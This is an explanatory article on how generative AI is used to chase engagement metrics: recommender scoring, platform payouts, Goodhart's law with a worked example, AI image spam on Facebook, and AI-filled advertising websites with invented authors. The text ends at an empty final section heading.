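# Generative AI that optimizes engagement metrics: content farms, children's video and click-driven spam

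## Engagement metrics, proxies and the feedback a generator receives

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. They have made bulk publishing very cheap, and people now use them to make articles, pictures, songs and clips by the thousand. Much of this material is made to attract clicks, views and watch time, which advertisers and platforms pay for. Content farms, which publish large volumes of cheap content to earn that money, existed before generative AI but used to need writers.

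Engagement metrics, such as clicks, views, watch time, likes, comments and shares, measure what users do with content. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines engagement as behavior that arises in the normal use of a platform and is "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. An engagement metric is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Its correlation with value is assumed, and may be strong, weak or absent.

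The common name for the output is AI slop. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, trace the word from dung and pig feed through 2010s forum slang to the Cambridge Dictionary, which in June 2025 added a sense covering very low-quality internet content, especially content made with AI. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, write that slop typically looks competent but has little substance, takes far less effort than it would without AI, and suits mass production. They also point out that calling something slop is a judgment. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, add that readers can consider human writing slop, and that plenty of AI text doesn't seem like slop to them. Li and Banks coded 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase, and included "audience-contested" in their definition. One of their examples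 is a 60-second AI melodrama about a jilted ginger cat, with 186.5 million views. Calling it slop assumes that those viewers got nothing from it. Any estimate of how much slop exists therefore depends on whose definition is used.

### How a post earns money

A post needs distribution before it can earn anything, and on most large platforms distribution comes from a recommender system, software that chooses and orders what each user sees. X (2026) has published code and documentation for its "For You" feed, so the steps there are on record. The software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the whole platform. A neural network then estimates the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions on each candidate, among them liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching, lingering and following the author. The score is a weighted sum:

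score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. After some adjustments, such as a markdown for repeated authors, the highest scores go to the top.

X's documentation gives no numbers for the weights, but a 2023 release, from when the platform was still Twitter, did. The Knight First Amendment Institute called it the first engagement formula that a major social media platform had published. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a file in that release, taken at face value, made a like worth half a retweet and a reply worth 27 retweets. One predicted reply therefore counted as much as 54 predicted likes, whether the reply was furious or grateful.

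Facebook similarly uses predicted behavior to rank posts from pages that a user may not follow, so a bulk publisher's account can reach a large audience without having one of its own. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026) lists predictions of how long a user will look at a post, and whether the user will like it, share it, take a screenshot of it or click the "X" on it. Search engines also learn from behavior. The September 2025 court opinion on remedies in the Google search case, excerpted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, describes Google recording which result a user clicks, how long the user hovers over a link and how quickly the user comes back. Google trains one ranking component, Navboost, on 13 months of such data.

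Website owners make money by selling advertising space, mostly through programmatic advertising, the automated buying and placing of ads, in which the advertiser often does not know the site. Google's *Updates to how publishers monetize with AdSense* (Taylor, 2023) announced that AdSense, the company's service for placing ads on other people's websites, would switch from paying per click to paying per impression. A page can then earn money from a visitor who sees the ad and leaves without reading a paragraph. Site owners keep about 68% of what advertisers spend, according to AdExchanger's *Google AdSense Changes Publisher Payouts; The Costs (And Gains) Of Generative AI*.

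The other route is creator payments, which platforms make to account holders according to views or other engagement. YouTube passes on 55% of net revenue from ads on a creator's ordinary videos. For Shorts, its short vertical videos, it pays 45% of the revenue allocated to the creator by share of views. TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024) sets out a formula for videos over a minute long that combines originality, play duration, search demand and audience engagement. According to Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026), Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, up 35% in a year. Of that, 40% went to Stories, photos and text posts, some of which cost almost nothing to generate. The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month* reported that AI-generated material qualifies for the Fast Track program if it is original to the creator.

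### What the counts leave out

| Metric | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions, views | Times an item appeared or began to play | Whether anybody paid attention |
| Click-through rate (CTR) | Clicks divided by times shown | Everything after the click, including disappointment |
| Watch time, dwell time | Seconds or minutes spent | Why the person stayed |
| Completion rate | Share of viewers who reach the end | Whether the ending was worth the wait |
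| Likes | Taps of approval | Whether the person believed a fake picture was real |
| Comments, replies | Responses written | Anger, corrections, mockery |
| Shares | Times users passed the item on | What the recipients made of it |

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) also argue in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that engagement can be poor evidence of what users value, since a user may reply out of anger, click to find out more, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. They treat an explicit like as better evidence of value than a click.

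The definition of a "view" varies both between platforms and within them. Since March 31, 2025, YouTube has counted a view each time a Short starts or replays, with no minimum watch time, but it bases payment on "engaged views", which require the viewer to keep watching. Facebook (2026) pays only for "qualified views", which exclude repeat views and views under five seconds. YouTube reports over 200 billion daily views of Shorts, which presumably include many from people swiping past.

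YouTube's own account of its recommender describes how the company found some of these gaps. It treated clicks as a sign of satisfaction until 2011, when it noticed that someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click through video after video of fans talking in their bedrooms. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time also counted late nights that people regretted, so the company began asking viewers for star ratings and counting only time spent on videos rated four or five. Few people answer surveys, so a model now predicts everyone else's ratings. High satisfaction doesn't show that a video is accurate, since a viewer may be very satisfied with one claiming that the Earth is flat. Human evaluators therefore judge the quality of news and science videos, and their judgments can override the other signals.

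Each fix introduced another proxy. YouTube now says its recommender aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. The Mozilla Foundation has argued that, despite such statements, the evidence suggests the platform still puts engagement ahead of well-being. YouTube does not publish the recommender's formula, so readers cannot tell from its documentation whether Mozilla is right.

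### Goodhart's law

Proxies tend to get worse when people lean on them. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, by way of Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together:

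- *Regressional.* Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal. The most-clicked of 50 headlines for the same article owes part of its lead to luck and teasing.
- *Extremal.* The proxy tracked the goal over the ordinary range, and selection moves outside that range. Watch time goes with interest for most videos, but a ten-hour loop can run all night in an empty room.
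- *Causal.* Somebody raises the metric by a route that does not pass through the goal. A publisher notices that readers spend longer on its better recipes, and puts six paragraphs of filler above the ingredients.
- *Adversarial.* Another party, with other aims, exploits the metric. A platform pays for views in the hope of good videos, and account holders send whatever gets views.

Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable because every inexact measure has it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the measure and the goal can change sharply as optimization increases.

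Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law with the story, possibly apocryphal, of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras. In their notation, the bounty adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goal. Creator payments have the same form. When views don't track value, the proxy is a poor one for the platform and the viewer, but a content farm paid by the view has little reason to care because its goal is very close to the metric.

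### One example with numbers

Suppose an item's measured engagement is *M* = *Q* + *S*, where *Q* is its value to the viewer and *S* is its power to capture attention regardless of value. Both follow bell curves centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for *Q* and 2 for *S*, so items vary more in their power to capture attention than in their value. These standard deviations are invented, and the results below depend heavily on the second. An operator publishes 100 variants and keeps the one with the highest *M*. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

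To find the *Q* one should expect at a given *M*, divide the covariance of *Q* and *M* by the variance of *M*, then multiply by *M*. Write *a* for the variance of *Q*, *b* for the variance of *S*, *c* for their covariance and ρ for their correlation. Then *a* = 1, *b* = 4, *c* = 2ρ, and

expected *Q* = (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) × *M* = (1 + 2ρ) / (5 + 4ρ) × *M*

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the same coefficient when the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves.

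If *Q* and *S* are independent, ρ is 0, the variance of *M* is 5 and its standard deviation is 2.24. The winner has an *M* of about 5.6, of which one fifth (about +1.1) comes from *Q* and four fifths (about +4.5) from *S*. Viewers get something better than average, but most of the winner's advantage comes from grabbing their attention.

If the correlation is instead −0.7, more arresting items tend to be worse. The variance of *M* falls to 2.2 and its standard deviation to 1.48, so the winner's *M* is about 3.7. The coefficient is −0.4 / 2.2, or −0.18, which makes the winner's *Q* about −0.7. The item that scores highest on the metric is therefore worse, on average, than one chosen at random from the hundred.

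The sign changes where 1 + 2ρ = 0, at a correlation of −0.5. Below that, harder selection lowers value:

| Variants published | Winner's *M*, in standard deviations above the mean | *Q* if ρ = 0 | *Q* if ρ = −0.5 | *Q* if ρ = −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | +0.7 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | +1.1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | +1.4 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | +1.7 | 0 | −1.0 |

In general, the threshold is minus the standard deviation of *Q* divided by that of *S*. If value varied more than grabbing power, the threshold would be below −1, the lowest possible correlation, so selection would always help. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume this in their bell-curve result, which is why the goal always rises in it.

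Assuming bell curves is also favorable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Roughly, if a few items have enormous pull, the item with the highest *M* is nearly always the one with the highest *S*, and the viewer gains nothing from its selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large discrepancies also go with small values of the goal, so maximizing the metric drives the goal to its minimum.

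How well engagement reflects what users want is an empirical question. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models users with inconsistent preferences, who may want one thing in the moment and another on reflection, and concludes that engagement is a good proxy for some platforms and kinds of content and a systematically bad one for others. YouTube reported some evidence that the two can align. When it demoted salacious and tabloid videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. The company is reporting on itself, but the result is plausible, since people who feel cheated may leave. Uploaders have a different incentive, because the uploader of a tabloid video collects its views, while the platform and every other uploader share the loss when a viewer leaves.

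### What cheap generation changes

An item breaks even when its views bring in what it cost to make:

break-even views = 1,000 × cost of the item / earnings per 1,000 views

At a hypothetical rate of $1 per 1,000 paid views, a clip that costs $200 to film and edit needs 200,000 paid views to break even, while a generated clip that costs ten cents needs 100. Kommers and colleagues see a benefit in this, because people want many things for which the audience has always been too small to justify production, and at near-zero cost somebody will supply them. But a clip that nobody particularly wanted also breaks even if 100 people let it run for the required few seconds.

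Low production costs also let an operator make many clips and select the ones that perform best. The $200 that paid for one filmed clip now pays for 2,000 generated ones, and the highest-scoring of 2,000 is about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. In the example above, that clip's *Q* would be about +1.5 if the traits were independent and about −0.9 if their correlation were −0.7. The platform also supplies a test audience for free. YouTube tells creators that it aims to give as many videos as possible a chance to find viewers.

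Platforms have restored some barriers to earning revenue. TikTok's program requires 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the last 30 days. On YouTube, a creator who relies on Shorts has needed 1,000 subscribers and 10 million valid views in 90 days to share in advertising revenue. From February 1, 2027, new applicants will need 20 million, or 8,000 watch hours in a year, and channels already in the program will share in Shorts revenue only while they have 10 million views over 90 days. These thresholds apply to a channel's total, so a hundred Shorts with 100,000 views each meet the 10 million requirement as well as one hit does. Once the channel has passed the threshold, the next video again costs almost nothing. YouTube warns that frequently posting content that performs poorly can hurt a channel over time. That is some deterrent to flooding the platform, but it is weaker for an operator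 who tests videos, drops the failures and repeats the successes.

### Who or what does the selecting

That testing can happen in three ways, and they differ in where the engagement numbers go.

Under selection by people, a person reads the metrics and decides what the generator makes next. Platforms supply these metrics. Facebook's dashboard, for example, shows approximate earnings per 1,000 qualified views, and Facebook advises creators to try different kinds of content and see what drives the best results. The image or video model never receives the metrics, and its parameters, the internal values that determine its output, don't change. "Autonomous" describes this process poorly because a person chooses the theme, writes the prompt and uploads the file, even if they don't know why one picture earned more than another.

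When software does the selecting, a program generates variants, publishes or scores them, and keeps those that do best. It may run an A/B test, in which users randomly get one of two versions and the program compares the results. It may instead use a reward model, a second model trained to predict which output will score higher, and discard most variants before any human sees them. The loop can be called autonomous because it can run overnight, but the enterprise as a whole cannot, since a person picked the metric and collects the money.

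Training a generator on an engagement metric adjusts its parameters to raise that metric. Everyone who uses the model afterward gets output that tends toward whatever earned engagement before, without having to publish a hundred variants and discard 99. The parameters are adjusted automatically, but engineers decide what counts as reward, which data to use and when to release the model.

Feedback can push a generator's output toward engagement without the model having a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant count evolutionary selection, in which each generation comes from what survived the last, among the pressures that produce Goodhart effects. If an account's operator keeps the most-viewed of 100 images, prompts for more like it, and repeats the process the next week, the account's output will score higher on the metric even though the image model has no representation of views. Training can also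 make the model itself tend to produce engaging output, but that tendency alone does not show that the model is pursuing engagement as a goal.

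## AI-generated image spam on Facebook

In 2023 and 2024, AI-generated pictures of log cabins, birthday cakes, starving children and Jesus spread across Facebook. Posters watched which pictures did well and made more like them. This is the first well-documented case of such selection by people. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, studied the accounts from outside. The news site 404 Media examined the guides and courses that taught people how to do this.

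### The 125 pages

Renée DiResta, at the Stanford Internet Observatory, and Josh Goldstein, at Georgetown University, looked for Facebook pages (public profiles for businesses, bands, causes and the like) that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Pages with no visible connection were using the same captions, such as "Made it with my own hands", so they started by searching for those captions in CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for tracking public posts. From each page they went on to others that shared its posts or helped run the same groups. They also found leads in Facebook groups whose members hunt for AI images. After several days, Facebook began recommending AI images to the researchers, and they followed those up too.

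They identified the images by eye. Some contained obvious mistakes, such as a figure with three hands. Others came in batches, with a page posting a few dozen images of snow carvings in one style, then a few dozen of watermelon carvings, then a few dozen of plates of sushi.

The search found 125 pages, which had a median of 81,000 followers and a mean of 146,681 in April 2024. (Some press reports give lower figures because they rely on DiResta and Goldstein's March 2024 draft, which covered 120 pages.) Some of the followers may not have been people. Fifty of the pages had changed their names, often from one about a completely different subject, and some gained followers in bulk before posting anything that could explain it. A touring band's page called "Rock the Nation USA" had about 9,400 followers before someone hacked it. It became "Life Nature" on December 29, 2023, and gained 328,900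 followers in the week from December 31.

Some posts got very high engagement. A picture of a kitchen with slightly wrong stove knobs got 40 million views and 1.9 million reactions, and was among Facebook's ten most-viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. Houses and cabins were the most common theme, appearing on 43 pages, compared with 13 for Jesus.

DiResta and Goldstein sorted the pages by how their operators used the attention they attracted. They called a page spam if it posted low-effort material at high frequency and either used clickbait to send people to an outside website or had inauthentic follower growth. Spam operators usually posted a striking picture and put a link in the first comment to a site loaded with advertisements. Some of those sites seemed to consist mostly of AI-written text. Scam pages deceived people about who ran them or what they sold. Their operators had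 stolen or bought the page, gave a false name or address, or offered products that did not exist. Accounts that looked fake also chatted with commenters about buying the object in the picture. The remaining pages often posted AI images without disclosing that they were AI-generated, but showed no clear sign of manipulation. The two researchers described some operators in The Conversation as innocuously trying to grow a following.

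Facebook also showed the images to people who did not follow the pages. According to Meta's quarterly reports, "unconnected posts", which come from sources a user has no link to, rose from 8% of feed views in mid-2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. Those figures cover posts of every kind, so they are little evidence of how much AI imagery reached users this way. The more direct evidence is anecdotal. The researchers' feeds filled up with AI images, but they had been clicking on such images for days. Two colleagues who had not been researching the images also saw them, and Reddit users complained of the same thing. DiResta and Goldstein wrote only that they "suspect" the recommender drove part of the engagement. Their suspicion seems well founded, since Facebook ranks posts by how it predicts users will engage with them, and these posts got a lot of engagement.

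### From prompt to payout

404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, published in August 2024, opens with a YouTube teacher named Gyan Abhishek showing viewers a Facebook page of AI-generated images of suffering. He stops at a skeletal old man covered in bugs and explains in Hindi that Indian audiences are emotional and will like, comment on and share such a picture. He then turns to a page of houses shaped like roosters and giraffes and says that its visitors are mostly American and that advertisers pay more to reach them.

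Teachers like him were part of a small industry. Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era*, a summary of the investigation, lists YouTube channels, dozens of guides on the marketplaces Fiverr and Gumroad, and Telegram channels full of ready-made prompts. The teachers earned money from YouTube ads and course sales, so they could make money even if their pupils didn't.

The next step was the prompt, which could be very crude. Tangermann's *Investigation Finds Actual Source of All That AI Slop on Facebook* reports that Abhishek suggested starting with "poor people thin body". Some people copied Hindi prompts from WhatsApp groups, put them through Google Translate and pasted the English into an image generator, usually Microsoft's AI Image Creator.

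Operators then posted as often as they could. According to Gizmodo, this meant dozens of images a day across several accounts, and sometimes hundreds for those with automated tools. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* describes operators in India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, where payouts that look small in the United States go further. They ranged from people making pictures by hand on their phones to larger operations running software. It also describes the business as a new form of a Facebook spam economy that had existed for years. An account that posted consistently could receive an invitation to Facebook's bonus program, which paid for posts that did well.

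How much Facebook paid for these images is hard to establish. Abhishek told viewers that it gave $100 per 1,000 likes and that a picture with 700 likes must have made $100, though at that rate it would have made $70. Another YouTuber, with 376,000 subscribers, put the rate at $3 to $10 per 1,000 likes, which would make the same picture worth between $2 and $7. People who address hopeful beginners have a reason to quote high numbers, so the lower estimate is safer. One spammer showed his earnings page on a podcast, and it listed $431 for a picture of a train made of leaves. At $3 to $10 per 1,000 likes, that would take about 43,000 to 144,000 likes, which is plausible because the most popular posts in DiResta and Goldstein's sample had around a million reactions.

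Some posts earned only a few cents and others hundreds of dollars, according to Gizmodo. At five cents a post, it would take 8,620 posts to match the $431 earned by the leaf train. Operators therefore had good reason to chase hits, and the obvious way to get one was to copy an earlier hit, their own or somebody else's. Formats spread this way as well as subjects. One page in the sample, "Love God &God Love You", mostly posted clickbait links before image generators became easy to use, then switched to posting large numbers of photos. DiResta and Goldstein think its operators may have believed that the recommender promoted photos more than links.

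Meta told 404 Media that many of the images broke no rule and that the program was working as intended, provided nobody was using bots to boost their reach. It also said that it encouraged creators to make high-quality content with AI tools. However, the program paid bonuses based on reactions, whether or not anyone at Facebook considered the leaf train high-quality content.

### Shrimp Jesus

The system's most famous product was Shrimp Jesus, a genre of pictures that combine Jesus with crustaceans. One of DiResta and Goldstein's examples, which showed Jesus as a crab worshipped by other crabs, got 209,000 reactions and more than 4,000 comments. Although a person wrote the prompt for each picture, probably no one planned the genre.

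Copying with small changes is enough to produce these strange pictures. Suppose a picture of Jesus does well on one page and a picture of a giant crab does well on another. Thousands of operators can see both and combine them in a few seconds. Most combinations get no likes, but one gets many. Within days, other pages post versions with a shrimp in place of the crab, or with more shrimp, because the teachers advise novelty. Abhishek said that more unusual pictures get more engagement. None of the operators needs to know why the original worked. After a few rounds, the pictures are very different from anything anyone would have thought to ask for at the start.

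This account is a reconstruction, but the crab picture is some evidence for it. Its caption was "Made it with my own hands!", which makes sense under a picture of a boy with a wood carving but not under one of a crab. People who don't know which part of a successful post mattered will copy all of it, including the parts that had no effect. However, an operator who pasted the same caption under every picture to save time would have produced the same mismatch. The image generator got no feedback from any of this and would have drawn other subjects just as readily.

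### Who was looking

Many comments congratulated the child on the painting, although both were AI-generated, and DiResta and Goldstein concluded that many users did not realize the images were synthetic. That conclusion is reasonable, but the comments are limited evidence for it.

Some of the commenters were probably not real. The researchers found accounts with stolen, mirror-reversed profile photos talking to people under scam posts, and follower growth that suggested fake accounts in bulk. They did not estimate what share of the praise came from such accounts. Real people who write "beautiful" under a picture of a cabin are not necessarily deceived, since they can like the picture without believing the cabin exists. Some of the 209,000 reactions to the image of Jesus as a crab presumably came from people who found it funny, and the count does not separate them from devout users. Engagement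 totals also include comments from people who posted "scam alert" graphics to warn others.

The kitchen picture got about one reaction for every 21 views. Nobody knows what the viewers who didn't react thought of it, or whether they noticed it.

The researchers describe in detail how their sample is biased. They found pages by searching for repeated captions, so repetition among the captions in the sample is expected. They recognized AI images by their mistakes, so they missed more careful operators, along with anyone who had posted fewer than 50 such images. The captions were overwhelmingly in English. The researchers interviewed no operators, so they had to infer motives. Those inferences are strong for pages that kept linking to the same website, but weak for pages that seemed only to be gathering followers. The 125 pages show that the practice existed and could reach tens of millions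 of views, but not what share of Facebook it made up.

### What Meta has changed

When DiResta and Goldstein sent Meta their findings in 2024, the company said it had acted against the pages engaged in inauthentic behavior and demoted the clickbait sites. In 2025 and 2026, Meta made broader changes to how it handles payments, originality and labels.

According to the Taiwanese article *2026臉書內容營利月賺兩萬真的還假的* (張, 2026), Facebook has merged the bonus program with its advertising programs into a single "content monetization" program, which is still by invitation and still pays according to performance. The article puts typical pay at $1 to $4 per 1,000 views, but also says that 6 to 10 million monthly views bring in NT$10,000 to 20,000 (a few hundred US dollars), roughly a tenth of the lowest rate or less. Perhaps most of those views do not qualify for payment. *Facebook lowers monetization threshold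 for new creators* (Shah, 2026) reported in June that the program had become easier to join.

Meta has become much stricter about copying. It began in 2025 with accounts that game distribution. Fortune reported that these accounts would lose views and pay for tactics such as captions unrelated to the picture, a rule that would have applied to Crab Jesus images. Meta's *Combating Unoriginal Content to Protect and Elevate Creators* (2025) then announced that accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's videos, photos or text would temporarily lose access to monetization and get less distribution for everything they share. By then, Meta had acted against around 500,000 accounts in half a year for spammy behavior or fake engagement. Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) defined originality more clearly. Material that a page's owner filmed or produced directly is original, while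 re-uploads and copies with a new border or caption are not.

These rules work better against stolen photographs than against AI-generated images. Software can match a stolen photograph to the original, but an operator who sees a successful image of a leaf train and generates another has copied only the idea, and the resulting file is new. Neither announcement mentions AI-generated content. Meta does say that creators who add no substantial creative value will lose distribution, and it could apply that to a page that posts hundreds of images of a wooden Jesus, but on the plainest reading those images count as something the operator produced.

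Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label in May 2024, but found that it was also appearing on photographs with minor edits, which surprised the people who had taken them. The company changed the wording to "AI info", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. Users had to label realistic AI video and audio themselves, but not images, so the kind of spam that had made the problem famous was exempt. A Meta help page gave an image of a person riding a bull as an example that needed no label.

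Meta extended its AI-labeling requirement to photorealistic still images on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). Hutchinson's *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (2026) explains that when Meta detects an unlabeled image, it stops recommending the post until the creator adds the label or successfully appeals. Repeat offenders face restrictions on the whole page, and pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person must carry an "AI-generated Page" tag or lose reach.

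Loss of recommendations is a serious penalty for a business that depends on reaching people who don't follow it. But the rule is aimed at deception. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, notes that obviously unreal material is exempt, so the fake kitchen now needs a label and Shrimp Jesus presumably does not. An operator who labels everything can post as much as before. Whether this hurts them depends on how many people stop reacting to a picture once they see the label, which may be very few if most viewers never minded. Čejková (2026), in *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, had already described Meta as moving from removing such content toward labeling it and leaving the judgment to users.

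Meta has also tended to enforce its rules late. In a 2026 case about a misleading post, it disabled three accounts behind the page for engagement abuse and inauthenticity, but only after the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked about the accounts. The page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, a program for creators. Docot (2026), in *Truth, a casualty in Meta’s content monetization program*, makes the same complaint from the Philippines, that the truth comes out after the operator has collected the money.

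### How common the images are now

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) provides the closest thing to a count. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook users saw "AI info" labels on more than 360 million items, and the labels appeared more than 380 billion times, or about a thousand views per item. These figures don't measure spam, because they include ordinary photographs edited with an AI tool and leave out AI images that nobody disclosed and Meta's systems did not detect. Spammers' images would tend to fall into that second group. The data is also two years old.

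More recent evidence consists of examples. Harrison Dupré lists fake veterans, faith healers and viking rockers on Meta's platforms in December 2026, and CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram* (2026), found AI-generated artwork "especially prevalent" on Instagram and Facebook. So the material is still easy to find. But a reporter who looks for fake veterans will soon see more of them, as DiResta and Goldstein did with cabins and cakes, so that reporter's feed is poor evidence of what other users see.

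## Websites filled by AI to earn advertising money

Some Facebook pages used AI-generated images to send people to websites loaded with advertisements. Other publishers get their visitors from Google. One of the largest known examples is Brown Brothers Media, a Singapore-based company that buys struggling publications and fills them with AI-written articles. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports a months-long investigation of the company for the news site Futurism.

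### Brown Brothers Media

Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, three brothers from Australia, founded the company in 2020. They created several of its early sites themselves. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) lists Hack Spirit, Ideapod, a site that Justin started with a Brazilian shaman, and one devoted to the teachings of the brothers' mother.

The company was producing cheap articles in bulk before it used AI. According to AV Club's *Read This*, a summary of the investigation, the brothers set up in Vietnam, where living and labor cost less, and hired gig workers there and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to write. Former insiders told Harrison Dupré and Christian that the company later fired a large proportion of its writers as it adopted generative AI. A few months later, in September 2024, Justin Brown posted a video in which he hiked through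 an Australian national park and warned that AI would take writers' jobs, without mentioning his own company's part in this.

The company bought more sites as it automated more of its work. Its purchases included DMNews in February 2025, the plant-based lifestyle magazine VegOut, and Space Daily, which had covered space for more than three decades. In November 2025 it paid a six-figure sum for Silicon Canals, an Amsterdam publication about European startups. Silicon Canals said when it announced the sale that it would keep its identity, editorial focus and editor-in-chief. Justin Brown wrote in *Expanding Our Network* that the company does not buy sites "to strip them for parts". Maggie Ortlieb, who founded VegOut and ran it for about ten years, said the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website".

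By Futurism's count, the network published many thousands of articles a month. Brown Brothers Media says that people check them all, and its *Editorial Guidelines*, last updated in April 2026, state that AI generates drafts, which editors "then substantially rewrite and verify". This is hard to believe given the size of the staff. Justin Brown has put it at more than 25, including designers and developers, while Kennedy (2026), in *In the midst of a national freakout over AI, here’s the latest*, relays that it appears to be no more than a dozen. Even at only 3,000 articles a month, 25 people would each have to handle five or six every working day, and a dozen people would have to handle eleven each. Someone could skim and approve articles at that rate, but not rewrite them and check their sources. This isn't proof, since freelancers may have done some of the work, but Futurism concluded that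 AI alone had written much of the sites' content.

*A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) describes two invented authors at Space Daily. "Dr. Katherine Chen" had supposedly spent fifteen years designing autonomous systems for deep space missions at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and "Dr. James Whitfield" was supposedly an aerospace medicine researcher at the European Space Agency. The European agency said it had no record of Whitfield working there. NASA declined to comment, but its website does not mention Chen.

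In a May 2025 press release, Brown Brothers Media claimed more than 50 million page views a month and credited Google search and Google Discover, a personalized feed that shows people articles they have not searched for. Only a site's owner can see its actual traffic, and the company had reason to impress people who might sell it a publication. However, outside estimates are in the same range. Kennedy reports a figure of up to 65 million a month, about as many as NPR, CBS News or The Washington Post, and Tangermann gives an estimated ten million for Space Daily alone. At a hypothetical $5 of advertising revenue per 1,000 page views, 50 million views would bring in $250,000 a month. Kennedy points out that Google ads bring in very little for a large news organization but can make a company with a dozen employees quite profitable.

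The sites earned money from page views, and their articles reflect this. A follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites and Turns Them Into AI-Powered* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), describes very long, emotionally manipulative headlines that often took the top places in Google News' personalized "For You" tab, and many slight variations on the same story. Each variation gave Google's software another chance to promote the story. According to the company's guidelines, editors, not AI, choose what to cover. If so, people did the selecting, as on Facebook, and the language model wrote what they asked for.

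After the reporters began asking questions, the company deleted vast numbers of articles and many of its fictional writers, including Chen and Whitfield. In a statement to Futurism, it conceded that before May 2026 it had used bylines that "did not identify real people", some with false credentials, and that this was wrong. Yet *Investing in Editorial Quality Across Our Network*, an undated post by Justin Brown, had assured readers that the company's writers were "real people with real expertise". The company said it had stopped using the false bylines in May and begun removing or correcting older articles. Both accounts of the deletions may be true, since the investigation lasted months.

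Brown Brothers Media has not completely given up invented authors. Its current editorial framework bans fabricated personas and false credentials but allows a pen name as an "editorial device" for personal essays if the byline page explains it. A reader who doesn't click on the name will still think the essay describes a real person's life. At the end of September, Harrison Dupré and Christian reported that the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily.

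### Why an old site is worth buying

The brothers could have put the same articles on new websites for a few dollars each. They paid for old ones because search engines can't directly measure an article's reliability, so they use indirect signs, such as how many other sites link to the publisher. For three decades, people linked to Space Daily when they found its reporting useful. Its reputation in search was therefore probably a reasonable proxy for reliability while journalists were writing the articles.

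When a site is sold, the buyer gets its web address and the links that point to it, but the people who earned those links leave, or stay and do something else. This is causal Goodhart, because the new owner gets a high score without doing the reporting that the score is supposed to reflect. AV Club attributes the company's Google rankings to the old sites' reputation together with the volume of new articles.

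Buying a site for its reputation can also pay off quickly. A site that costs $200,000 and then draws ten million page views a month, as Space Daily reportedly did, would earn back its price in four months at the hypothetical $5 per 1,000 views. After that, the owner can let the site's reputation decline without losing money on the purchase.

An author's biography is a similar proxy, since readers who cannot check an article about spacecraft can still see that a NASA engineer is listed as its author. In a post on editorial quality, Justin Brown wrote that the company added machine-readable labels to its pages so that search engines could identify its publications and authors. If the labels covered authors like Chen, the company was giving search engines fictional credentials too.

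WIRED's Kate Knibbs found that another operator, an entrepreneur in Serbia, was running more than 2,000 such sites, according to the awards entry *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*. They included the Hairpin, a beloved blog that had shut down, the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and a former official Vatican website. Kennedy describes Uprise RI, a progressive news site in Rhode Island whose founder left in 2023 without protecting its name. A new owner now runs it automatically, with human-looking avatars as its reporters.

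*Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) reports that after Clickout Media fired a journalist, an AI-generated reporter continued under the same byline. The company specializes in "parasite SEO", the practice of placing pages on an established site to benefit from its search ranking. SEO, or search engine optimization, is the work of making pages rank higher.

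### How advertisers pay without knowing it

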